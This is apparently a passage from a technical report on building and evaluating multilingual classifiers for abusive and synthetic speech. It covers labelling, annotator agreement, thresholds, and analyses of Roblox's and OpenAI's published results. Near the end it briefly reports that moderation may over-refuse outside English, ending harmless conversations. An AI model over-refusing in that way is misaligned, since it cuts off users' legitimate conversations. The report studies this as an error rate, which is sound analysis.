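| Jordanian Arabic | 82.74 | 76.29 | 76.04 |

An operator that serves Nigeria with a classifier trained on British and American speech should expect a result closer to 74 than to 100. Scores for single varieties are unreliable, however, as the Jordanian result was better without Jordanian training clips.

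SoftPrompt-TSD had an AUC of exactly 100 in 35 of the 53 varieties. Each variety has only about 42 test clips, about 23 of them toxic. If one toxic clip in 20 were hard to detect, a test with 23 toxic clips would have a 31% chance of containing none of the hard ones. Discarding every clip that annotators disagreed on also removed many of the cases a moderator would find difficult.

When the languages are listed alphabetically, all 32 varieties from Nigerian English to Zulu scored 100, compared with three of the 21 from Afrikaans to Dutch. Luck and easy clips can't explain this pattern. Alphabetical order has nothing to do with how hard abuse is to detect, so the team may have prepared the later languages differently. MuTox also did better on the later languages, with an average AUC of 88 compared with 77 on the earlier ones.

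Synthetic speech is one possible cause. The study doesn't report how many clips are synthetic, or whether toxic clips are more likely to be synthetic than non-toxic ones. If they are, a classifier could score well by recognising synthetic speech instead of toxicity. On the 21 varieties from Afrikaans to Dutch, SoftPrompt-TSD averaged 86, and the two best earlier classifiers averaged 82. This gap is a more believable estimate of its advantage than the ten-point gap across the whole test set.

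### Choosing a design

In most cases, the choice of model setup should depend first on the number of labelled clips, then on whether the encoder covers the language and how often speakers mix languages. The ranges below are rough and rest mainly on the experiments with 10 and 100 clips per class and with 4,000 clips per language. These all used synthetic speech, so a team working on abuse may need more clips.

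A team with no labels or audio in the target language can't train a separate or partly separate model for it. To detect synthetic speech, the team can still use the method in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, which learns to remove language information without audio in that language. In every other case, the shared classifier should remain as a fallback for uncertain and mixed clips, and a language-specific version should replace it only after outperforming it on the same test clips.

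| Labelled clips in the target language | Does the encoder cover the language? | Do speakers often mix languages? | Design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Either | Shared classifier; also a cascade for abuse, or removal of language information for synthetic speech |
| None | No | Either | No dependable option for abuse in the words; for synthetic speech, a shared detector trained on varied fakes |
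| About 10 to 50 per class | Yes | Either | Frozen encoder with prototypes or a small head trained on all languages together |
| About 100 to a few thousand | Yes | Rarely | Shared classifier tuned on the target, or an adapter or prompt for the language |
| About 100 to a few thousand | Yes | Often | One classifier tuned on all the languages together, including mixed clips |
| About 100 to a few thousand | No | Either | Adapters inside the encoder; for synthetic speech, also a small detector with hand-designed features |
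| Many thousands | Yes | Rarely | Shared encoder with tied heads or adapters; a full separate model only if it clearly does better |
| Many thousands | Yes | Often | Shared classifier with language-specific parts that a router can mix |
| Many thousands | No | Either | Further training of the encoder on the language, then a shared or separate head |

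## Collecting and labelling speech in a new language

Most designs for a new language need at least a hundred labelled clips in that language, and all need a test set labelled by native speakers. The main expense in collecting abusive speech is finding it, because most conversation is harmless. A team can generate as much synthetic speech as it likes, but genuine speech recorded under the same conditions is scarce.

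### Finding suitable audio

The best source of speech is the service where the classifier will run. Roblox trains its model entirely on its own voice chat. Researchers outside a company usually rely on public recordings, which can differ greatly from what a moderator hears. When Bell and colleagues relabelled the English and Spanish test clips of *MuTox*, they found many fragments of Bible passages and sermons. Results on such clips are a poor predictor of how well a classifier will work on teenagers shouting in a game.

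The source of the recordings also affects how much abuse they contain. Luo and colleagues sorted the Mandarin clips in *ToxicTone* into 13 topics. Half of the gaming clips were toxic, compared with 23% of those about beauty and fashion.

The law may restrict how a team uses a recording even if it is public. European Union law treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data, so a team needs a legal basis for using it even if the speaker posted it online. Some US states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. Existing datasets can also have restrictive licences or none. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 collections of synthetic speech and found that eight had no licence. Of the 33 public ones, four forbade commercial use.

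Public audio can also disappear. *MuTox* originally had about 150,000 clips in 30 languages, but when Zuo and colleagues tried to download it, some links no longer worked. After filtering, they had 16,097 usable clips in 14 languages. A team that depends on links to other people's recordings may not be able to repeat its own test a year later, so it should secure the right to keep copies.

### How rarity raises the cost

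If 1% of clips on a platform are harmful, a team has to label about 20,000 random clips to find 200 harmful ones. At ten seconds each, that is about 56 hours of audio. Labelling takes much longer than listening. Bell and colleagues' annotators spent 30 to 45 seconds on each clip, though the clips lasted only two to eight seconds. If three annotators each labelled all 20,000 clips at that pace, they would need 500 to 750 hours in total. Bell and colleagues' annotators also corrected transcripts and noted mentions of social groups, so a simpler task would go faster.

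The number of harmful clips determines how precisely a test can measure recall. If recall is p and the test has n independent harmful clips, the 95% margin of error is roughly

m = 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a recall of 60%, this gives:

| Harmful clips | Random clips needed at 1% prevalence | Hours of audio | Margin on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 3,800 | 11 | ±16 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 28 | ±10 points |
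| 200 | 20,000 | 56 | ±7 points |
| 800 | 80,000 | 222 | ±3 points |

The larger Bengali test set in *MuTox* has 38 toxic clips. If a classifier had a measured recall of 60% on it, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 76%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many toxic clips, so random sampling is prohibitively expensive for a team that wants to detect a five-point improvement in every language.

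### Pre-selecting clips

Most teams therefore use a lightweight classifier to choose which clips people will label. For English and Spanish, Costa-jussà and colleagues ran the text classifier Detoxify on transcripts and sampled clips across its categories of toxicity. They also included clips that scored below 0.5 in every category. Annotators confirmed toxicity in 16% of the 20,000 English clips and 19% of the 20,000 Spanish clips. If 1% of clips were toxic, finding the same 3,243 toxic English clips by random sampling would have meant labelling over 320,000 clips.

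For each of the other 28 languages, the team looked for the 2,500 clips most likely to be toxic, then added random clips to bring the set to 4,000. It combined Detoxify with ETOX, which looks up words in lists for 200 languages, and took at most 200 clips for any one listed word so that a few common swear words wouldn't dominate. Detoxify supported only five of these languages, so for the rest the team ran it on the English sentences paired with the clips in the source collection. A Vietnamese insult with a mild English counterpart would therefore have received a low Detoxify score.

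This method worked much better in some languages than in others. In the larger test sets, 24% of the German clips were toxic, compared with under 3% of the Bengali ones. In Mandarin, the two selectors never flagged the same clip. Differences in how people speak in the source recordings could explain some of the variation, and weak word lists probably explain some too.

Abuse that the selector misses enters the test only among the randomly chosen clips. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may favour toxicity that is visible in text. A calm threat made of ordinary words is unlikely to be in it. Suppose that a selector finds 60% of all abuse, and that a new audio classifier catches 80% of the abuse the selector found but only 30% of what it missed. A test on the selected clips would give a recall of 80%, but the true recall would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

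*ToxicTone* shows that a team may not know how much toxic speech its selector misses. Luo and colleagues ran a Chinese text classifier on transcripts of 770,000 clips and kept about 52,000 that scored above 0.75. Annotators found 16,727 of these toxic, but nobody labelled the other 718,000. If 1% of those were toxic, the selector found 70% of the toxic clips, but if 5% were, it found 32%. The team noticed that the selector rarely picked up explicit sexual content, and used a word list to add 600 more clips. A text classifier would have had just as much trouble finding sarcasm in polite words, even though the dataset was meant to capture tone.

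The harmless clips in *ToxicTone* are also unusual, because the text classifier flagged nearly all of them as toxic. They are useful for training a classifier to avoid false alarms, but the false positive rate on them will probably be much higher than on ordinary conversation.

A team can estimate how many toxic clips its selector misses by labelling a random sample of the rejected clips. If Luo and colleagues had labelled 2,000 of their rejected clips and found 20 toxic, they could have estimated that between about 0.6% and 1.4% of all the rejected clips were toxic. That would mean the selector had found between 62% and 81% of all toxic clips, a range narrow enough to be useful.

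To estimate recall from both groups together, the team has to weight each clip by wᵢ = 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is the probability that the team chose clip i for labelling:

recall = (sum of wᵢ over harmful clips caught) / (sum of wᵢ over all harmful clips)

In this example, each of the 20 toxic clips from the rejected pile would count as much as 359 selected clips, so a few could change the result considerably. Using several selectors that work in different ways leaves less abuse in the rejected pile. User reports, local word lists and an audio classifier that responds to angry voices would each find clips the others miss.

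### Writing guidelines and choosing annotators

Annotators need to know what not to flag as well as what to flag. The *MuTox* guidelines exclude harmless slang, such as "cops" for police officers, and hatred of things other than people, such as a film. They also exclude obscene-sounding language that isn't aimed at people. But they list common swear words as toxic without requiring that they be aimed at someone, so annotators could reasonably disagree about a player who swears after losing a game. The operator of a children's game would probably want that flagged. A team should settle such cases with examples before labelling begins.

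The published examples in *MuTox* are in English. A team extending an English classifier can translate its existing guidelines or ask native speakers to write new ones. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) gave annotators of written posts in English, Urdu and Spanish the same guidelines in translation, with some local adjustment. The annotators trained together and discussed, for example, that calling someone a dog is an insult in Urdu. Each language had only three annotators, all postgraduate computer science students in their twenties, so the discussion could easily have missed insults common among other groups.

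Local knowledge also matters within a language. For *BIDWESH* (2025), speakers of three regional dialects of Bangla translated 3,061 sentences of hate speech into each dialect and then labelled the translations. They could recognise offence that speakers of standard Bangla might miss. But translations may omit insults that originated in the dialect. The translators also knew what each sentence was meant to convey, which made labelling easier than it would be for someone hearing a new clip.

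Neither study compared translated guidelines with locally written ones on the same material. Translated guidelines let a team compare error rates between languages because they define a threat, for example, the same way in each, while locally written ones are more likely to cover the abuse that speakers encounter. The sensible compromise is to translate the main categories and have native speakers write the examples, exceptions and word lists. If they add a category, as Luo and colleagues did with sarcasm, annotators should record it separately so the team can leave it out of comparisons with English.

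Policies also change after labelling. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* describes giving the model a separate classification head for the old policy, so it can still learn from older clips without being pushed towards outdated decisions on new ones. This only works if the team has recorded which version of the guidelines applied to each clip.

Being a native speaker doesn't qualify someone to judge every variety of a language. Bell and colleagues chose English annotators who spoke different varieties, including British and American English. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), annotators judging written test sentences in Southeast Asian languages agreed fairly well on whether most of the sentences were hateful, but less well on whether a sentence sounded natural or needed more context. *SEAHateCheck* suggests that differences between speakers of the same language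 may explain the lower agreement.

Some clips are ambiguous even to the right annotator. Bell and colleagues told annotators not to guess a speaker's identity, so they usually answered "cannot say" when they heard a slur that the speaker might have been reclaiming. This rule avoids stereotyping speakers by accent but removes more clips from dialects in which such words are common. Longer clips would help, because many of the two-to-eight-second clips began or ended mid-sentence. Bell and colleagues also advise annotators to rely on the audio rather than the transcript, since some clips that seemed ambiguous became clearer when annotators listened again.

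### Agreement and the final label

Simple agreement between annotators can be misleading when abuse is rare. If two people each label a random 1% of clips as abusive, they will agree on 98% of clips without having listened to any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In this example p_e is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802. If the two annotators agreed on 99% of clips, kappa would be only 0.49.

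*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives figures for several datasets of written hate speech:

| Language | All annotators agreed | Kappa | Share labelled hateful or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 76% | 0.71 | 55% |
| English | 75% | 0.28 | 9% |
| Amharic | 53% | 0.60 | 73% |
| Somali | 36% | 0.36 | 39% |

The Yorùbá and English annotators agreed unanimously about equally often, but kappa was far lower in English, largely because hate was much rarer there. Somali and Yorùbá posts each had four annotators, so the number of votes doesn't explain the difference in agreement between those two languages. The annotators might have had different training, or the Somali posts might have been harder to label. Either way, a classifier can't be expected to match every Somali label when the annotators disagreed so often.

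The rule for combining annotators' votes matters more than it may seem. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 clips, 100 are harmful. Three annotators each recognise 80% of the harmful clips and wrongly mark 5% of the harmless ones as harmful, and their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to label a clip harmful | Harmful clips labelled harmful | Harmless clips labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 1,412 |
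| Two | 90 | 72 |
| Three | 51 | 1 |

Even with a majority vote, 72 of the 162 clips labelled harmful would be mistakes, so a perfect classifier would appear to miss 44% of the abuse. Real annotators tend to mislabel the same difficult clips, so the numbers would differ, but small error rates would still do more damage when harm is rare.

*Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) used the one-vote rule for written posts because a post that makes anyone uncomfortable should be flagged to some degree. It warns that requiring unanimity teaches a model to flag only obvious offences. PolySpeechTox kept only clips with unanimous labels, which also makes a test easier. The one-vote rule suits material with a lot of abuse, but in the example above it would produce a test set of mostly false alarms.

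A second round of review works better than any of these rules alone. In the first round, at least two of Bell and colleagues' three annotators agreed on 98% of clips. Each annotator then checked the majority labels and flagged any they disputed. The annotators for each language discussed the flagged clips, about 7% of the total, and resolved most of them. In the 10,000-clip example, a team could send every clip with at least one vote for harm to a second round. The team would review about 1,500 clips, and only one harmful clip would go unreviewed.

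### Splitting by speaker

All clips from one person should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a classifier can learn the voice of someone who is abusive in the training clips and flag that person's test clips, whatever they say. Clips from one conversation should also stay together, because they share background noise and often a dispute. Repeated wording can cause the same problem, since several Common Voice volunteers may read the same sentence. Costa-jussà and colleagues balanced their splits by type of toxicity and source, but they don't describe separating speakers.

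Having many clips from few speakers also makes a test less precise than the number of clips suggests. If each speaker contributes k harmful clips, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's successes on clips from the same speaker, the effective number of clips is about

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Several clips from one speaker tell a team less about a classifier's recall than the same number from different speakers, because the classifier's results on one person's clips tend to be similar. If 20 speakers each provide 10 harmful clips, and results for the same speaker have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 clips are worth about as much as 71 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71). The margin of error on a recall of 60% then grows from 7 to 11 percentage points. A team should therefore limit how many clips it takes from each person.

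### Protecting annotators and speakers

Pre-selection makes labelling cheaper but more unpleasant. At 40 seconds per clip, an annotator labels 90 clips an hour. About one of those would be abusive if the clips were random and prevalence were 1%, compared with about 29 in a collection like *ToxicTone*, where about a third of clips are toxic. Annotators may hear the same total number of abusive clips, but with fewer harmless ones in between.

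Costa-jussà and colleagues warned annotators about the content and allowed them to withdraw, as did Luo and colleagues. Zuo and colleagues went further by requiring breaks, limiting daily exposure and providing psychological support. A limit should count abusive clips as well as hours, for the reason above. Mixing in more harmless clips also helps protect annotators and makes them less likely to expect abuse in every clip.

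Speakers need protection too, and most of them never agreed to be in a dataset. Zuo and colleagues collected public speech comments and removed usernames, profile details and links that could identify people. But a voice can also identify a speaker, and people may name themselves or others in the recording. Restricting access to the audio offers more protection than removing names, although it makes independent checks harder. Asking volunteers to record abusive sentences solves the consent problem but makes the recordings less realistic. An, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* with ten people, who knew what the scripts contained and consented to research use only.

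### Labelling by machine

Machine labelling reduces both the cost and the amount of abuse that people must hear. Liu and colleagues cite both as reasons for automating the labels in Roblox's training data. The company started with almost no labelled audio but had years of experience in moderating text chat. Its pipeline, as Roblox describes it, has three steps:

1. Split the audio wherever there is a pause, so that each piece contains roughly a sentence.
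2. Transcribe each piece with an open-source speech recogniser.
3. Run the company's text filter on the transcript and attach the resulting categories to the audio. The filter combines a neural classifier, trained on text that people had labelled, with hand-written rules.

Roblox estimated that collecting enough human labels would take years, whereas the pipeline needed only weeks. The amount of training data grew quickly:

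| Release | Languages | Machine-labelled hours | Human-labelled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 (English) | 2,400 | None reported |
| 2025 | 8 | Over 100,000 | Some, amount not published |
| 2026 | 30 | 250,000 | 29,000 |

The human-labelled part of the 2026 data is about 12 times as large as the entire 2024 training set. Listening to it once would take one person more than 14 years of full-time work, so few other organisations could copy this approach in full.

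Even large datasets contained few examples of some kinds of abuse. In the data that Liu and colleagues used in 2024, 225 hours of English were machine-labelled as racist, but only 15.5 hours of German. Roblox had so few examples of references to drugs or self-harm that it initially merged them into an "other" category. From 2025, it chose abusive speech more often than harmless speech for its training data.

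Errors in transcription and text classification become errors in the labels. If the recogniser preserves 80% of abusive phrases in English and the text filter recognises 80% of those, the pipeline labels 64% of the abuse correctly. In a language where the recogniser preserves only 30%, the pipeline labels 24% correctly. If it also flags 0.5% of harmless clips in both languages and 1% of clips are abusive, then 56% of the clips it labels abusive in English really are, compared with 33% in the other language.

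A classifier can learn a good deal from labels this poor if the mistakes are random. Let α be the chance that the pipeline labels a harmless clip abusive, and β the chance that it labels an abusive clip harmless. If neither depends on anything else about the clip, the probability of an abusive machine label for sound x is

P(machine label = abusive | x) = α + (1 − α − β)·P(abusive | x)

As long as α + β is below 1, the right-hand side rises with the true probability of abuse. With enough data, a classifier trained on the machine labels would therefore rank clips in the same order as one trained on perfect labels. This helps explain why Roblox found that large amounts of imperfect labels worked well.

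But many of the labelling mistakes are systematic. If the speech recogniser always transcribes a particular slang insult as a similar-sounding harmless word, every clip with that insult gets the wrong label. The classifier then learns that the insult is harmless, and more data makes it more confident. The same happens with accents that the recogniser transcribes badly and with threats conveyed by tone. These errors are probably most common in languages with little recorded speech, where human labels are also hardest to obtain.

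Roblox acknowledges that labels based on transcripts can't capture everything in voice chat. Since 2025 it has trained its classifier first on machine labels and then on human ones, which correct some of the errors in the machine labels. With the 2025 release, recall on English voice chat rose from 30.9% to 59.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. Roblox also changed the model's architecture and used far more machine-labelled speech, so it is unclear how much the human labels contributed.

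Test data needs human labels, because a classifier tested against machine labels can score well by repeating the pipeline's mistakes. Roblox used its moderators to label test data, and Liu and colleagues had several annotators label each test clip. But for German and Portuguese, they lacked enough human labels for a validation set, so they used machine labels to choose the best version of the model. Before relying on machine labels in a new language, a team should have native speakers check a few hundred clips that the pipeline flagged and a random sample of those it didn't. The errors they find will show whether to improve the recogniser, add words to the text filter or collect human labels for particular kinds of abuse.

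### Synthetic speech as training data

Text-to-speech software can also provide examples of rare abuse by reading written insults aloud in many voices. Each clip takes its label from the text. An and colleagues trained a classifier on about 14,000 English clips made this way and tested it on 300 synthetic clips and 300 recordings of people reading the same sentences. Accuracy was 71.0% on synthetic speech and 71.4% on human speech.

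This is encouraging, but the volunteers read prepared sentences in quiet rooms, so their recordings were much closer to synthetic speech than a real argument would be. The classifier also located only 28% of the hateful moments in the human recordings, compared with 44% in the synthetic clips, although it raised fewer false alarms on the human recordings.

More recent evidence from speech recognition shows how misleading a synthetic test can be. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) trained a recogniser on cloned children's voices. Its word error rate was 2.1% on synthetic speech but 16.4% on real children, compared with 8.8% on those children for a recogniser trained on real recordings from the same collection. Adding real speech to the synthetic training data narrowed the gap, with error rates of 1.9% on synthetic speech and 9.2% on real speech.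 An abuse classifier doesn't have to recognise every word, so its accuracy may drop less on real speech, but a test on cloned voices can't establish that.

The words can be synthetic as well as the voices. *PersonaHate* (2026) used language models to generate English hate speech from the perspective of different personas. Classifiers trained on it did well on other datasets, but the paper doesn't present synthetic text as a replacement for what people write, because synthetic text may not reproduce a platform's norms or social context. The problem is probably worse in languages where language models had less training text. If a model mostly translates English insults into Amharic, a classifier trained on its output will learn insults that Amharic speakers rarely use.

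Synthetic speech is better suited to adding clips that are abusive in tone, which are hard to find by selecting on text. For *Beyond Content*, GPT-4o wrote sentences that were harmless as text, and a speech synthesiser read them in the voices of characters chosen to sound, for example, menacing. This produced 12,816 English clips. Two experts labelled the whole dataset, which also includes nearly 20,000 genuine recordings, agreeing with a kappa of 0.82. As with PolySpeechTox, though, a classifier might score well just by recognising synthetic speech.

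The same risk arises whenever a team adds synthetic abuse to real harmless speech. The team can avoid it by producing an equal number of harmless clips with the same voices and software. Synthetic clips can then supplement the training data, particularly for rare categories, but the test set should consist of real speech.

### Genuine and synthetic clips for detectors

A test set for a synthetic speech detector needs suitable genuine clips as much as it needs synthetic ones. In each language, the genuine and synthetic clips should match in microphones, background noise, compression, length and mix of speakers, as in the bilingual test described earlier.

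Staněk and colleagues found that 25 of the 39 datasets they examined covered a single language, usually English or Chinese, and only eight covered more than two. Many took their genuine speech from the same few sources, such as VCTK or the volunteer audiobooks of LibriVox. A team might therefore train on one dataset and test on another without realising that both contain the same recordings, and so overstate how well the detector handles new speech. Staněk and colleagues couldn't measure the overlap exactly because many datasets don't list the speakers or recordings they used.

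The best approach is to record or license real speech in the target language first and then clone the same speakers. A team can also convert a real recording into a spectrogram and rebuild the waveform with a vocoder, which preserves the words, timing and much of the background noise. These rebuilt clips show only what the vocoder changes, so the collection also needs fakes from complete text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. Nine of the 39 datasets used a single synthesiser or don't list the synthesisers used, which makes it hard to work out why a detector fails.

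To check for mismatched recordings, the team can train a small classifier on only each clip's length, average loudness, highest frequency and amount of silence at either end. If this classifier can tell genuine clips from fakes in Turkish, a large detector could use the same differences. Some of them may be real signs of synthesis, but the team should equalise whatever it can and test again.

Someone who agrees to read a text aloud hasn't necessarily agreed to let researchers clone their voice, publish the clone or make it say something abusive, so the consent form should have a separate question for each use. It should also explain whether the speaker can withdraw later, since deleting the original files won't remove copies that others have downloaded.

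## Setting thresholds and checking accuracy in each language

Once native speakers have labelled a test set, a team can choose the score above which the classifier flags a clip. A threshold chosen on English can fail in a new language even if the classifier ranks the clips there equally well. Suppose that scores for harmless English clips follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and that scores for harmful clips follow N(2, 1). A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless clips and 37% of harmful ones. The table shows what the same threshold does in four other languages:

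| Scores in the new language | AUC | False positive rate | Recall | Recall with a new threshold at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in English | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| All 1 point lower | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% | 37% |
| All 1 point higher | 0.92 | 9% | 75% | 37% |
| Only harmful clips 1 point lower | 0.76 | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Recall falls to 9% whether all scores drop or only those of harmful clips do, but the false positive rate distinguishes the two cases. If all scores drop, hardly any harmless clips cross the threshold, and lowering it to 1.33 restores the English recall. If only the scores of harmful clips drop, the false positive rate stays at 1% and no threshold can help, so the team needs better training data or a different design. Borodin and colleagues found low detection rates with a carried-over threshold, but either case could explain them because the study tested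 no genuine speech.

### Choosing the threshold

A team can set a threshold for a fixed false positive rate with harmless clips alone. For a rate of 1%, it scores the clips and picks the value that only the top 1% exceed. Harmless clips are easy to collect because most speech is harmless, but the top 1% of a small sample is only a few clips. With 1,000 harmless clips, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. In the English example, recall would then be between 28% and 45%. With 10,000 harmless clips, the false positive rate would be between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

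Teams without labels can flag the top 1% of all speech in each language, but this catches a smaller share of harmful clips where abuse is more common, because harmful clips take up some of the places in the top 1%. The method works tolerably where abuse is rare. In the example, recall drops from 37% to 32% if 1% of clips are harmful, and to 17% if 5% are.

Some operators want scores that they can read as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the clips that score 0.8 are harmful. Roblox calibrated the 2025 version of its classifier for its own voice chat. Calibration depends on how common harm is, so it doesn't carry over to a language where harm is rarer. If harmful clips otherwise sound the same, and the harmful share changes from π₁ to π₂, the odds that a clip is harmful change as follows:

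new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

If a clip has a 50% probability of being harmful when 3% of all clips are harmful, the same clip has only a 9% probability when 0.3% are. A team can recalibrate fully by fitting a logistic curve to the scores of labelled clips in each language, which requires both harmful and harmless clips. If the curve rises with the score, the ranking of clips stays the same.

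Developers of a classifier with several categories also have to decide how to divide the allowed false positives among them. For the 2025 version, Roblox used the same threshold for every category within a language and flagged a clip if any category exceeded it. If the Mandarin filler *nèi ge* often triggered the discrimination category, for example, Roblox would have to raise the shared threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 1%, and the classifier would miss more harassment and sexual content. Setting a separate threshold for each category avoids this but requires more test clips.

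Setting a different threshold for each language also requires a language identifier, whose mistakes affect who gets flagged. Suppose that scores in language A match the English example and all scores in language B are one point lower, so that the thresholds are 2.33 and 1.33. If the identifier mistakes 10% of A's clips for B, those clips get a threshold that flags 9% of A's harmless clips. The overall false positive rate in A rises from 1% to 1.8%, and all the extra errors affect speakers whose language was misidentified. Bafna and Wiesner found that these speakers often have second-language accents.

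### Roblox's results in 30 languages

The most detailed public results for abusive speech come from the model card for Roblox's 2026 classifier. Roblox set a separate threshold in each language to give a 1% false positive rate, then measured recall. It was 67.9% in English, 75.2% in Polish and 69.6% in Thai, but only 29.5% in Czech, 29.7% in Greek and 30.2% in Arabic. Recall was below 40% in 11 of the 29 languages, counting Croatian and Serbian as one. Since each language already had its own threshold, changing the thresholds can't close these gaps without flagging more harmless speech.

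Roblox's announcement gives an overall recall of 61%, weighted by how much people speak each language on the platform. The unweighted average of the 29 rows is 48%, and 22 of them are below 61%. If Czech made up 1% of speech, doubling its recall to 59% would raise the weighted average by 0.3 points, and a fall to zero would lower it by the same amount. The weighted average is a reasonable estimate of the share of abuse Roblox catches if abuse is equally common in all languages, but a Czech parent or a team launching in Greece needs the recall for Czech or Greek.

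Precision on the card is harder to interpret. It is 94.9% in Polish and 68.5% in English, which suggests that a flag in Polish is far more reliable. But precision also depends on the share of test clips that are violations, π. With recall R, precision P and false positive rate F,

π/(1 − π) = P·F / [(1 − P)·R]

For English this gives 0.685 × 0.01 / (0.315 × 0.679) = 0.032, so about 3% of the English test clips were violations. For Polish the same calculation gives about 20%. The last column below shows what precision would be if every language had the English share:

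| Language | Recall | Precision on the card | Implied share of violations | Precision at the English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3% | 69% |
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 20% | 71% |
| Thai | 69.6% | 92.7% | 15% | 69% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% | 17% | 55% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | 11% | 49% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6% | 49% |

Polish loses almost all of its advantage. Russian falls from well above English to well below it, and about half of the flags in Czech, which looked nearly as good as English, would be wrong. At a fixed false positive rate and a common share of violations, precision depends only on recall, so it adds nothing to the card's recall column for comparing languages.

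Recall isn't perfectly comparable across languages either, because pre-selection may have picked unusually obvious violations in some, such as Polish. However, the Russian and Arabic test sets also contain many violations, and recall was low in both.

Comparing the 2026 card with the one from 2025 produces a puzzle. Roblox reports that recall improved by 14% relative to the earlier version across the eight languages that both support, weighted by use. Yet in the published tables, recall rose only in English:

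| Language | Recall, 2025 card | Recall, 2026 card | Implied share of violations, 2025 | Implied share of violations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.2% | 67.9% | 3% | 3% |
| German | 74.1% | 67.4% | 3% | 3% |
| French | 69.8% | 61.8% | 3% | 3% |
| Spanish | 63.2% | 59.7% | 5% | 4% |
| Korean | 64.6% | 59.4% | 5% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 58.0% | 51.0% | 9% | 3% |
| Italian | 52.4% | 49.9% | 11% | 6% |
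| Japanese | 57.7% | 49.5% | 2% | 3% |

If the two tables used the same clips, a 14% gain would require English to make up roughly nine-tenths of the speech in these languages. More likely, the test sets changed. The implied share of violations fell by two-thirds in Portuguese and by almost half in Italian, which is very unlikely with the same clips and labels. The newer model also has to detect requests for personal information within the same 1% false-positive limit. Roblox probably ran both versions on new test sets to calculate the 14%, but it hasn't published that comparison by language, so a German operator can't tell from the cards whether upgrading would help.

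Even 1% is a high false positive rate for automatic penalties. A player with about an hour of harmless speech, split into 240 clips of 15 seconds, would get 2.4 false flags on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 91%. The rate on the card is a common point for comparison and doesn't show which thresholds Roblox uses in live chat.

Other companies can now use the classifier. ROOST, an organisation that distributes open-source safety tools, added it to its collection and notes that most open safety models can't process audio. A new operator has to set its own thresholds because its users will have different microphones, languages and habits from Roblox players, and its rules may differ. A workplace calling service, for instance, might have little reason to flag dating.

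### Voice assistants

In 2024, OpenAI tested the classifier that blocks GPT-4o's speech in voice mode when the voice isn't the chosen preset. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in all other languages combined, and recall was 1.0 in both groups. The task should transfer well between languages because the classifier only has to compare voices, but pooling the other languages could hide a poor result in any one of them.

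OpenAI also warned that its moderation might over-refuse outside English, ending more conversations than necessary. The warning isn't specific to the voice classifier, so these over-refusals could also come from the text moderation that OpenAI ran on transcripts. But the voice classifier's slightly lower precision outside English is consistent with the warning. If voice deviations were equally common in both test sets, a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.96 means that the classifier blocked about a quarter more acceptable conversations outside English.

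How often the classifier is wrong when it ends a conversation depends on how rare deviations are in real use. If half of the test conversations contained a deviation, the false positive rate would be about 4% in English and 5% in other languages. At those rates, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, about 98% of the conversations that the classifier ended would contain none. OpenAI doesn't give the share of deviations in its tests, so the real false positive rate could be much lower.

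OpenAI's card for GPT-Live, a newer voice model from July 2026, includes more speech tests but gives no results by language. The tests use deliberately difficult user recordings and synthetic prompts, and OpenAI grades the assistant's answers by category of harm. Testers also tried to provoke unsafe behaviour "across languages" with the outer safeguards switched off. These exercises can reveal weaknesses in particular languages, but they don't measure how often the live checks interrupt a harmless conversation in Turkish or miss a harmful one.

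### Dialects and unsupported languages

A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate for a language overall can give a much higher rate for some of its speakers. Suppose that 90% of harmless clips come from speakers of a majority dialect, with scores following N(0, 1), and 10% come from speakers of a minority dialect, with scores following N(1, 1). A threshold of 2.59 gives an overall false positive rate of 1%, but it flags 0.5% of the majority's harmless clips and 5.6% of the minority's.

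A team can look for such differences by recording speakers' regions in the test set, with their consent, and calculating the false positive rate for each group. It needs at least several hundred harmless clips per group, from many speakers. Setting a separate threshold for each dialect is rarely a good solution, because dialects are even harder to identify than languages and people would face different rules because of their accent. It is better to add more harmless speech from the minority group to the training data. Until the classifier is retrained, the team can send flags from the affected region to human reviewers instead of issuing automatic penalties.

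OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o followed its safety rules equally well across accents, using 27 English voices from speakers in many countries, and found no variation. The test used synthetic versions of the voices, which may not have reproduced every feature of the accents. It was also only in English, and it covered the assistant's behaviour rather than that of the classifiers around it.

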